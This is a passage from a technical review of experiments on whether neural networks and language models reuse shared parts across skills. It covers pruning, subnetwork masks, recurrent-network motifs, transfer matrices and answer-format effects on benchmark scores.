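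As described earlier, some ability at the second puzzle often came back too. Some neurons had high scores for most subtasks in both puzzles. An ablation matrix built from these neurons would make the puzzles appear to share parts, although they have no input bits in common. Some of this overlap may be real, because both puzzles end by combining three parities into one, and a network could use the same neurons for that step. But the overlap varied greatly with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Some networks separated the puzzles cleanly, so the task did not require the overlap.

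Further training could also separate the two puzzles. Michaud and colleagues trained a network on the first puzzle for another 10,000 steps with a group penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. They could then prune more neurons, and retraining no longer brought back the second puzzle at any level of pruning. A better pruning method than their simple one might have separated the puzzles without this step. Sharing that appears in one network's ablation matrix may be an accident of training, so it is worth repeating the experiment on several networks.

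### Cutting out a subroutine

A neuron has many weights, and removing it removes them all. Lepori and colleagues looked for subnetworks among individual weights instead. For the odd-one-out puzzle described earlier, with its "inside" and "touching" rules, their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the full puzzle.
2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed. The search favours small masks that can solve a version of the puzzle in which only "inside" matters.
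3. Test the masked network on two sets of puzzles. In one set the odd image breaks only the "inside" rule, and in the other it breaks only the "touching" rule.
4. Invert the mask, so that the subnetwork is gone and everything else remains, and run both tests again.

If the network has a separate subroutine for "inside", the masked network should do better on the first set, and the inverted one should do better on the second.

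Lepori and colleagues applied the method to two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and to BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. BERT-Small had to find the odd sentence out in puzzles about grammatical agreement, such as whether a singular subject has a singular verb. A third image network, a vision transformer, did not learn the image puzzles well enough to be tested.

The differences mostly went in the expected direction, but their strength depended on the task. ResNet50 models trained on a rule combining number and contact had a small, separable subnetwork for contact, while the computation of number seemed to be spread out. Lepori and colleagues also ran the mask search on networks with random weights as a control, because the search is itself a kind of training and might create the subroutine it is meant to find. In three cases, including the number subroutine, the results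 did not differ significantly from this control. Pretraining made the subnetworks more reliably separable in BERT-Small but made no clear difference in the image networks.

So ordinary training sometimes produces separable subroutines. The method finds only subroutines the researcher thought to look for. Because each network learned only one composite rule, these experiments could not show subroutines being shared between rules.

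Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber had used similar masks in 2021 and concluded that networks reuse very little. According to Lepori and colleagues, the 2021 study found different subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained on both. On SCAN, a benchmark of simple commands, a subnetwork that solved one portion of the data often failed on another. Lepori and colleagues reply that the earlier work never looked for a subnetwork that performs a specific operation, such as the "repeat" operation that turns "jump twice" into two jumps. The reply leaves the question open, because nobody had shown that a network trained on SCAN contains such a subnetwork.

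### Recurrent networks that reuse a memory

Finding a part that serves several skills requires training one network on several tasks. Neuroscientists have done this with recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another at every time step, allowing the network to retain information through a delay. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained such networks on 15 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction, retains it through a delay and responds in the same direction. The MemoryAnti task is the same except that the network responds in the opposite direction. A separate rule input specifies the task.

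In earlier lesion experiments on networks of this type, silencing one cluster of units lowered performance on the tasks that needed a particular computation and left the other tasks unharmed. To find out why, Driscoll and colleagues searched the networks for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that persist as long as the input stays constant. The fixed points that stored a direction formed a ring, with each place on the ring standing for one direction. Driscoll and colleagues call a structure like this, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

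They tested for sharing between tasks by gradually changing the rule input from one task's value to another's and tracking the fixed points. For MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring moved smoothly from one task to the other, which suggests that both tasks use the same memory. The relevant fixed point jumped between two tasks with little in common, one requiring a delayed response in the opposite direction and the other an immediate response in the same direction. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because another route between the two inputs might have been smooth.

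The motifs explained which tasks each lesion impaired. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced one cluster, performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, the network still took in the direction normally but could no longer turn the memory into a response. Silencing another cluster impaired the tasks that require an opposite response and barely changed the fixed points for MemoryPro. The compositional hypothesis predicts this pattern. Three of the 15 tasks had at least one stage with a motif that no other task used, but they could still share motifs in other stages, so even those three need not be atomic.

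To test whether small networks share parts only because they have few units, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large, without the random noise they had used elsewhere. These networks shared motifs too. The clusters lined up with individual units only in networks whose units could not have negative activity. When units could go negative, similar groupings of tasks appeared along directions that did not align with individual units, so a researcher who ablated units one cluster at a time would have missed them.

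*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies the cluster-lesion design to networks trained on five choice tasks, silencing shared and specialised clusters in turn. It measures separately how often the network completes a trial and how often a completed trial is correct. Otherwise, a lesion that only stops the network from responding would look like the loss of a skill.

Driscoll and colleagues also ran a transfer experiment much like the one proposed above for telling part structures apart, in which a network learns two skills and is then given a third. The MemoryAnti task needs an "anti" motif, which reverses the direction, and a memory motif. DelayAnti uses the anti motif, and MemoryPro uses the memory motif. The researchers trained networks on different sets of tasks, then froze all the connections and trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti.

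| Earlier training | Motifs available | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Anti and memory | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | Anti and memory | About as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Memory only | Slow and variable |
| None | Neither | Much slower, or not at all |

Earlier training on two well-chosen tasks helped as much as training on fourteen, so the benefit came from having the right parts and not from the amount of training. Freezing the connections did not rule out new parts, since some of the networks in the third row formed a new anti motif through the rule input alone while still reusing the old memory. The three tasks with motifs of their own generally transferred less well, although one was easy to learn either way.

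Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, adapted this experiment to test measures of similarity between networks. They trained 72 recurrent networks in each of several conditions, which differed in whether the networks had first practised none, some or all of the subtasks of a compound task, and in whether their connections were frozen. If the account by Driscoll and colleagues is right, the more subtasks a network has practised, the more closely it should come to resemble networks trained freely on the compound task. Of the three measures compared, only Dynamical Similarity Analysis gave this order. It compares how activity changes from moment to moment, while the other two compare only the shapes that the activity traces out.

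Guilhot and colleagues used the expected order to grade the measures, so their result does not independently confirm shared motifs. It does show that two popular measures can miss shared structure that other methods detect. The researchers also tested Mamba models, a newer kind of sequence model, and found signs that these may learn simple tasks without changing their recurrent dynamics, so shared motifs may depend on the architecture.

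### One addition module for two kinds of input

Recurrent networks are a long way from language models. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sums in which either number could be given directly or through a variable. For example, after "c=1, b=17, a=42", the answer to "b+19" is 36. The sums wrap around at 59, so 42 + 19 gives 2. In the notation used earlier, the two skills would be:

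- P(sum of two given numbers) = {add}
- P(sum with variables) = {look up variable, add}

Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs from training, in every form, so that the network could not answer them by memorising. If the network never saw 1+3, it also never saw "c+3" when c was 1. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions in the sum during training. The trained network correctly answered 99.4% of the withheld pairs and 99.6% of the sums with a variable in an unfamiliar position.

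The network gets these answers in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up the name of its variable, so 17 carries the label "b". The equals sign, where the answer will appear, picks up the names or numbers in the sum.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose label matches. If the sum contains an ordinary number, it attends to that number directly.
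3. The MLP block receives the two numbers added together as patterns of activations, and converts them into the answer.

The third step works the same way whether or not the numbers came from variables. Exoo and colleagues compared the activations entering the MLP for sums of the same two numbers written with and without variables, and found that they pointed in almost the same direction. They also isolated the part of the network that does the addition and ran it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. It got 99.94% right. The MLP neurons' responses rise and fall in a repeating wave as each number increases, which is a known solution for sums that wrap around.

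The order of learning fits this picture. The network learned to add given numbers in roughly the first 5,000 training steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables then rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, just as the mechanism for matching labels appeared. Until some time after step 14,500, it kept failing on sums with the variable b as the second number, a position where it had never seen b in training. A mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests that lookup could develop so quickly because, once the MLP can add, attending to the right assigned number immediately improves the answer, so training strengthens that connection.

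Networks had to train on at least about a quarter of all number pairs before they could add the rest. They handled sums with two variables reliably only when the training data included at least one such sum for every five with no variables.

*Assign and Add* is the clearest case here of a transformer sharing a part between skills, but its design made sharing easy. Exoo and colleagues left out the first layer's MLP because the task didn't need it. The remaining MLP came after the lookup, so one copy could serve both skills. Sharing is harder for questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", which may require a second copy of the lookup. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) proves that a transformer with three blocks can apply three functions in a row, one per block, without writing down the intermediate results. If any function can come at any step, each block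 needs its own version of every function. Such a network would generalise well but share few parts in the sense that ablation can test. The detailed analysis in *Assign and Add* covers only one training run, although a second run showed similar jumps in accuracy at different times.

### Separate inputs that later layers mix up

A network that represents features separately may still fail to combine them correctly. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, tested whether separate features are enough by giving them to networks from the start. The task was to draw a blurry spot at a given position in a square image. One set of inputs encoded the horizontal coordinate x and another encoded the vertical coordinate y, so the two were fully disentangled (no input depended on both). The training images had no spots in one region,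 such as the centre, but included every value of x and every value of y in other combinations.

When asked for a spot in the missing region, the networks typically drew several, most of them in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues traced the errors to memorised images. The networks blended training images that had the right x with others that had the right y, instead of drawing one spot where the two coordinates meet. Measurements at each layer showed that x and y became steadily more entangled towards the output.

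Two changes fixed the problem. One was to turn each coordinate into its own image-sized pattern early in the network, with a penalty that kept the patterns simple. For the other, Liang and colleagues added the parts to the training data, as images of single vertical and horizontal stripes that each show what one coordinate means without the other. Trained on stripes and a few spots, the network learned to draw spots in the missing region. The amount of data it needed grew in proportion to the image width, N, compared with roughly N³ when it trained on spots alone.

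Finding separate features in an early layer is therefore not enough to establish the compositional hypothesis, because the later layers may use memorised combinations.

### What more data and larger networks changed

Liang and colleagues studied small networks on a single task, but some failures of this kind go away with scale. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built families of tasks by combining up to K of M modules. Each module was a set of weights, and a task was the small network obtained by adding its modules' weights. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 modules, and each module can also contribute at different strengths. Redhardt and colleagues trained plain feedforward networks on some combinations and tested them on others.

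With more training tasks and larger networks, performance on the new combinations rose until it was nearly perfect. This was not guaranteed, since a larger network also has more capacity to memorise. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed level of error, a network can handle the whole family with a number of neurons that grows linearly with M, while memorising every combination takes exponentially more. They could not prove that training will always find the solution that uses fewer neurons.

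Which tasks were used for training mattered as much as how many. Every module has to appear in at least one training task, and the modules must not split into groups that are never combined with each other. If modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, the data don't determine how a module from one group combines with a module from the other. Performance also fell when some modules appeared very rarely, but not when a few were unusually common.

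These conditions are not sufficient in general. The networks that drew spots failed even though they had seen every x and every y and the combinations were well connected. The two studies differ in the kind of output, the amount of training data and the shape of the gap in it, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. In both studies, failure looks similar inside the network. When Redhardt and colleagues gave the list of modules directly as input, networks that failed on new combinations had lost that information in their deeper layers. In networks that succeeded, a simple linear readout could recover the modules from the activations, even when the input specified the task only through examples.

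Redhardt and colleagues found a similar correlation in four image-generation models. The easier it was to read the requested concepts from a model's activations, the more often the model combined them correctly in a picture. But a network that performs many different tasks correctly must distinguish between them somehow, so its success partly explains why the modules can be recovered. Recovering them does not show that each module has its own part in the network, or that later layers use the modules separately.

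### From small networks to large ones

The recurrent networks and *Assign and Add* show that ordinary training does not always give each skill its own machinery. They provide much less evidence about how often a large language model shares parts, because the invented tasks favour sharing in ways that ordinary text may not. The tasks' parts recur constantly in clean combinations, and the researcher can ensure that training covers them. Redhardt and colleagues point out that for real data, nobody knows the full list of parts or how well the training set covers them. They also cite many studies in which large models do worse on new combinations than on familiar ones and the gap does not close as the models grow.

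A large model also has more ways to solve a problem, including the memorised answers, copied parts and shortcuts described earlier. Experiments on small networks often remove these options by withholding combinations from training or by leaving only one place where a computation can happen.

The methods may not carry over to language models either. After working with parity puzzles, Michaud and colleagues tried to cut Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, down to a specialist in the programming language Python. They removed the neurons that seemed to matter least for Python and retrained what was left. After enough retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well. If the model has distinct parts for Python, this way of scoring neurons did not find them.

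## Transfer from one skill to another

Researchers who run transfer experiments on a large language model have to infer which shared parts might explain the pattern of gains and losses. In 2026, several groups did this for whole sets of skills at once.

### How researchers measure a transfer matrix

The method comes from computer vision. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) trained a network for each of 26 visual tasks, froze the part that encodes the image, and trained a small readout to solve each of the other tasks from that encoding. Transfer from surface direction to depth worked better than the reverse, even though surface direction can be calculated from depth. Chen and colleagues applied the method to language models with their skills graph, and found that the result depends heavily on how the data is divided into skills. The graph had 97.4% of the possible arrows when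 they treated each type of instruction in one dataset as a skill, but only 3.9% when they treated each source of legal text as a skill.

For a language model, the procedure has five steps:

1. Test the starting model on every skill. These scores are the baseline.
2. Make one copy of the model for each skill, and train each copy on its skill with the same budget.
3. Test every copy on every skill, using the same prompts and scoring as for the baseline.
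4. Repeat the training with several random seeds. Repeating only the tests measures luck in testing and says nothing about luck in training.
5. Subtract the baseline from each score. To compare different target skills, also divide by how much each one could have improved.

There are several ways to do the last division. *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026), which studies languages instead of skills, divides the gain from another language's data by the gain from an equal amount of extra data in the target language. A value of 1 means the other language's data was just as useful. A simpler option is to divide by the gain from training on the target skill itself.

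### Six negotiation games

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to a 4-billion-parameter model. Its system, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning. The model plays a game and receives a score for the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, two players divide a set of items. In Craigslist and Marketplace, they negotiate the price of a single item. In Job Interview, they negotiate five terms of a contract, and in Calendar, the time of a meeting. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the change from the baseline.

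| Trained on (row), tested on (column) | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | +0.073 | +0.015 | −0.036 | +0.002 | +0.069 | −0.024 |
| CaSiNo | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.009 | −0.016 | +0.030 | −0.006 |
| Craigslist | −0.019 | +0.018 | +0.265 | −0.032 | −0.035 | +0.317 |
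| Job Interview | +0.027 | +0.035 | +0.010 | +0.115 | +0.072 | −0.013 |
| Calendar | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.151 | −0.168 | +0.239 | −0.002 |
| Marketplace | −0.025 | −0.012 | +0.184 | −0.108 | −0.033 | +0.664 |

Transfer was far larger between the two price games than between any other pair. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Craigslist training produced the larger absolute gain, but Marketplace also had more room to improve. Relative to the gain from training on the target game itself, Marketplace training transferred more, achieving 69% of that gain (0.184 of 0.265) compared with 48% for Craigslist training (0.317 of 0.664).

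The models' behaviour suggests that Craigslist and Marketplace might share two tactics, opening low and hiding one's price limit. The untrained Craigslist buyer opened below its own target price in 3% of games, and in 78% after training. In Marketplace, 62% of the untrained buyer's opening messages gave away its price limit or budget, and training almost eliminated this. These tactics help in both games, but Calendar has no price to haggle over. This is roughly the pattern that the compositional hypothesis predicts.

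The evidence has two weaknesses. The two largest values outside the diagonal come from the Craigslist and Marketplace models, the only ones that imitated example negotiations before reinforcement learning. Imitation seems to have produced most of the transfer from Craigslist to Marketplace, since a model that had only imitated Craigslist negotiations already scored 0.444 on Marketplace. Hua and colleagues also report uncertainty from repeated tests, not from repeated training. A gain of 0.317 is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but many of the changes of 0.01 or 0.02 could be.

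A second experiment cast doubt on one of the matrix's negative cells, the one for the effect of Calendar training on Craigslist scores. Hua and colleagues trained a single model on all six games in sequence, starting from the model that had imitated Craigslist negotiations. Its Craigslist score was 0.397 at the start and 0.614 after the Calendar stage. The two scores come from different test sets, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of a fall. Calendar training may harm only models that have not yet learned to haggle.

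The matrix was still useful for planning. When Hua and colleagues used it to choose the order of the games, the final model averaged 0.627 across all six, compared with 0.562 when the order was designed to go against the matrix.

### Mathematics, science, logic and puzzles

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, another 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles came from a collection of 36 types. The table shows gains in percentage points.

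| Trained on (row), tested on (column) | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Almost any training improved mathematics, but little besides logic training improved logic, and little besides puzzle training improved puzzles. Under the share rule, the gains in mathematics would mean that knights-and-knaves problems contain nearly all the parts of school and competition mathematics, which is hard to believe. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the model had been trained on a lot of mathematics before the experiment but on few logic problems or puzzles, so almost any reasoning practice elicited its mathematical ability. They acknowledge that they did not distinguish this explanation from overlapping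 knowledge or training dynamics.

The experiment also shows why all the runs need the same baseline. Yang and colleagues measured each run's gain from its accuracy at the first step. For mathematics, this starting accuracy ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, although every run began with the same model. Logic training therefore shows a larger gain than science training (24.2 points against 20.8), even though the logic-trained model finished with lower accuracy (60.6% against 62.6%).

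The order of training also mattered. In a separate evaluation, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Training on mathematics first raised this to 40.8%, but training on mathematics afterwards cut it to 25.4%. Science training lowered logic performance whichever came first. With three domains, training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave 63.8% on logic, compared with 88.1% for logic alone and 95.4% for all three domains mixed. Transfer from science to logic can't be summarized in a single number, because logic performance fell by 7.6 points when science came first but rose when the domains were mixed.

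### The same training on two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. One was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and the other Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Some of those changes were tiny, but others were not:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 before → after | Gemma-3 before → after |
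|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Science questions (Science) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| Use of software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The models differ in their makers, their earlier training and how much mathematics they learned. Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been trained to follow instructions, and Qwen3-14B-Base had not. On MATH500, a standard mathematics test, Qwen3 rose from 75.5% to 87.4%, while Gemma-3 rose only from 80.9% to 82.9%. We can't tell from this comparison which difference reversed the transfer.

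Cheng and colleagues propose a mechanism that would allow such reversals. In their model, a network first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies it picks. Training rules out the strategies it does not favour and keeps the original proportions among the rest. If the network always carries out a strategy correctly, its success rate on a new task becomes

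p(after) = p(favoured and suitable) / p(favoured)

where both probabilities on the right come from the network before training. For example, suppose that mathematics training favours writing equations and listing cases, while the new task needs either listing cases or drawing a diagram.

| | Equations | Cases | Diagram | Guessing | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 5% | 55% | 35% | 30/40 = 75% |
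| Model B | 30% | 10% | 55% | 5% | 65% | 10/40 = 25% |

The two models have the same strategies available and receive the same training. They differ only in how often they used the strategies beforehand, yet one improves by 40 points and the other loses 40.

Transfer can also depend on the training method. Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3 to imitate written solutions to mathematics problems. Its score on competitive programming fell from 21.0% to 11.9%, whereas reinforcement learning had raised it to 23.6%. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast on five basic skills, including calculation and fact retrieval. Imitation often strengthened one or two skills and lowered others below their starting level, while reinforcement learning gave a more even profile.

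A transfer matrix therefore depends on the model and how it was trained, as well as on the skills. To argue that two skills share parts in general, a researcher needs to find the same pattern in several models. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, a 2026 study of transfer between languages, found that the strongest and weakest pairs were largely the same across four models. Researchers have not yet shown the same consistency for the skills matrices.

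### Moving a fitted filter between tasks

Researchers can also test transfer without retraining the model. They find one or more directions that improve performance on one task when used to adjust the model's activations, then apply the same adjustment on another task. Because the weights never change, the model can't forget anything or learn anything new.

*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steers robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The researchers recorded activations from 15 attempts at a task and separated the successes from the failures. For each group, they built a filter that scales activations along each direction by λ/(λ + c), where λ is how much the group's activations vary along that direction and c is a constant. Activations along directions with a lot of variation pass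 through almost unchanged, and the rest shrink towards zero. They then combined the two filters to keep directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. When the robot next attempts the task, the combined filter adjusts the network's activations at one layer.

Miao and colleagues then used filters fitted on one task to steer behavior on another. They measured how far the source task's failure directions lay within those of the target task. This overlap predicted how much the filter helped on the target task, with a correlation of 0.30 across ten kitchen tasks and 0.49 across seven tasks in more varied kitchens. Overlap between success directions did not reliably predict this benefit, with correlations below 0.13 in absolute value.

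These correlations are modest, accounting for 9% and 24% of the variation in gains. The significance tests also treat the 90 pairs from ten tasks as independent, although each task appears in 18 of them. The reported gains are hard to reconcile with the main results. One borrowed filter reportedly raised the success rate by 80 percentage points on a task that the robot already completed 60% of the time.

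If the pattern holds up, it fits neither hypothesis about skills well. The tasks share a way of failing, which need not involve any of the parts in P(s). Ten skills could each have a separate representation and still fail in the same way, and one filter would then help them all.

### Learning the answer format

A model can score higher on another task because it has learned how to present an answer. Most tests use a program called an extractor to find the answer in the model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answered "B) 5 m/s" in an ordinary sentence. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it wrote the same answer in a LaTeX box. The extractor read only boxes, so the test marked the first answer wrong and the second one right.

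To measure this effect, Lyu scored the same outputs from four published 7-billion-parameter models, and from the models they were trained from, in two ways. With extractors copied from public code, the average gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics was 22.5 points. With an extractor that could read an answer in either form, it was 4.0 points. Across all the comparisons with a clear reported gain, 82% of the gain was due to format. The figure was 77% when other language models were used as independent readers, and 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box. One 32-billion-parameter model with a different training recipe showed almost no format gain, so the 82% figure does not apply to every model.

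*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for transfer between two mathematics tests. Training on school word problems raised accuracy on harder problems by 13 points under strict scoring but only 3 points under lenient scoring. Models also tend to learn the format early. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), which trained models on many types of reasoning problem, rewards jumped at the start because the models had learned the required format.

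This probably affects the science column in the results from Yang and colleagues. Their model began at about 10% on the science test, which has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that many answers were missing or unreadable. Mathematics training raised the score to only 19.6%, still below chance, so the 9-point gain may not reflect any improvement in science.

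Researchers can easily control for gains from formatting. They can rescore the saved outputs with an extractor that accepts any clearly stated answer. They can also train one more copy with a reward for format alone and use it as the baseline. Lyu cites earlier work in which a reward for boxing any answer achieved about half the gain of the real reward on MATH500. Boxing an answer is, in a sense, a part that many skills share, but it belongs with the general abilities that P(s) excludes. Formatting affects the negotiation scores less because they depend on the deal the players reach. If the models had mostly learned to make valid moves, scores in all six games should have improved.

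### Drawing out an ability the model already had

Training on one skill may make a model use an ability it already had but rarely showed. Researchers test for this by letting the original model try each problem many times and measuring pass@N, the share of problems it solves at least once in N attempts. If the original model catches up with the trained one when N is large, the training probably changed how often the model finds a solution rather than whether it can find one.

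Cheng and colleagues ran this test with up to 1,024 attempts. On a 2024 mathematics competition, training raised Qwen3's single-attempt score from 15.7% to 33.5%, but with 1,024 attempts the original model solved 90.0% of the problems and the trained one 83.3%. On BoxNet, a task outside the training data on which the original model rarely succeeded, mathematics training raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. The gain on BoxNet does not prove that the model learned a new ability, since training could have made the model use a strategy more often that it previously used in less than one in a thousand attempts.

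The test doesn't work for multiple-choice questions. The original Qwen3 scored 100% on a hard science benchmark when given 1,024 attempts, but a model guessing at random would almost certainly do the same. For such questions, researchers need to check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Two skills might share parts even if the model already had the ability before training. Mathematics and BoxNet might share a search procedure, and training on one might make the model use that procedure more in both. But a gain on the untrained skill could also come from a general tendency to write longer solutions or to try again after an error. To separate these explanations, researchers can train another copy of the model on unrelated problems that reward the same general habits, and subtract its gain from the first copy's.

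### Overlapping data and unequal room to improve

Two skills can appear to share parts because their datasets overlap. Yang and colleagues drew their science problems from science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so some of the transfer from "science" to mathematics may come from practicing mathematics. Removing duplicates would not solve this, because a physics problem can contain the same algebra as a mathematics problem without sharing a sentence. A better control is to remove every training example that exercises the target skill, then retrain.

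Another approach is to vary subject and task separately. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did this for harmful behaviour instead of skills, with three subjects, such as medicine and finance, and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. In one of its models, transfer was strongest between examples of the same task, even when the subject changed, which shared subject matter can't explain. Zamir and colleagues dealt with the problem by labelling the same 4 million images for all 26 tasks, so no task had an advantage from its choice of images.

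A cell can also be close to zero because the target skill has little left to gain. In the negotiation matrix, CaSiNo's own training added only 0.027, so no other game could be expected to add much. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, measure this room to improve before looking for transfer. If S(N) is accuracy after training on N of the target's own examples, then

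headroom = S(10N) − S(N)

using ten times the normal budget as the reference. On a widely used set of 15 tasks, a small model had almost no headroom: ten times more data added about 2 points. Fourteen ways of reusing earlier training then produced no gain larger than the variation between random seeds. A matrix for those tasks would have looked atomic whatever the network contained. Researchers should therefore report headroom for each column and leave a cell blank where there is too little to measure.

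### Forgetting that hides shared parts

Training on one skill can damage another even if they share parts, because it may overwrite the parts they don't share. In the five-skill example, training on digit addition could strengthen {read digits} and {add} while erasing {compare}. The score on the mixed task would then fall, although the model would still have two of the three parts the task requires.

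Mixed training helps reveal such sharing. Meng and colleagues compared a model trained only on a target task with one trained on an equal mixture of that task and an earlier one, keeping the number of target examples the same. On a numerical reasoning task with 10 target examples, well-chosen earlier data raised the score by an average of 6.6 points over five seeds, about as much as 10 more target examples would have. Earlier data chosen without regard to the target gave less than half the benefit, so most of the gain came from the choice of task rather than from having more data.

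Training on the earlier task and then on the target gave no reliable gain on the same problem. Meng and colleagues conclude that later training erases the useful changes unless it keeps including the old examples. A researcher who used only this sequential method would have found no transfer between the two tasks, even though one clearly helps the other.

Relearning is another control. If a model's score on one skill falls after training on another, the researcher can retrain it on the first skill and count how many examples it needs to recover. If it needs far fewer than the original model needed, it has kept something useful. To measure how much of that speed comes from the retraining itself, the researcher can train a copy on unrelated material for the same number of steps.

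## Transfer from separate skills to their combination

A model can also learn several skills separately and then be given a task that needs all of them. In the five-skill example, digit addition and digit comparison together cover every part of the mixed task, "Which is larger, 17 + 25 or 40?" The share rule therefore predicts that a compositional network that has learned both skills needs no further training for this task.

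That prediction assumes that combining the parts adds no difficulty. But a model may have both parts and still fail to use them in the right order or pass the result of one to the other. The difficulty also depends on whether the model can write out its working. If it writes "42" after adding 17 and 25, it can read that number as it would read any number in a question, so the machinery that compares given numbers can also compare this one. If it has to give only the final answer, the sum must reach the comparison step inside the network.

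### Learning to combine string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. The model first wrote solutions with the definitions in view. The researchers then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to memorize what each function does. For example, one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

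In a second stage, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on one set of functions and tested it on combinations of the remaining functions. The model could write out its reasoning, but reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final string. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to imitate its own correct solutions.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
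| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation of correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Mistakes on single functions don't explain the first row. The model in that row got about 90% of single functions right, so if its errors were independent and combining functions added no errors, it should have solved about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples.

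The wrong answers suggest that the model already had the basic skills before reinforcement learning on pairs but did not use them together. On triples, more than half the responses from the models without this training ignored the combination altogether. One model carefully worked through a function that interlaces two strings and never mentioned the second function in the question. Most other errors came from misreading how the functions were nested. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong.

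The training also did more than draw out an existing ability, judging by the many-attempts test described earlier. On chains of five functions, the model trained on single functions and pairs scored 4 percentage points higher than the first-stage model with one attempt per problem, and about 25 points higher with 1,024 attempts.

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether practice at combining string functions helps with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, it could write 95 + 18 − 14. None of the models had trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning.

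| Basic skills learned first | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | Single functions and pairs | Complete failure |
| Strings and Countdown | None | about 17% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | about 20% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% |

Reversing a string has nothing to do with adding numbers, so the gain in the last row suggests that the two tasks share some part involved in combining steps. That part might keep track of intermediate results or might just be a habit of working through a problem to the end. The third row controls for the general effects of reinforcement learning, but training on single functions gives little practice at long solutions. A better control would reward long solutions that involve no nesting.

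### How much practice at combining is enough

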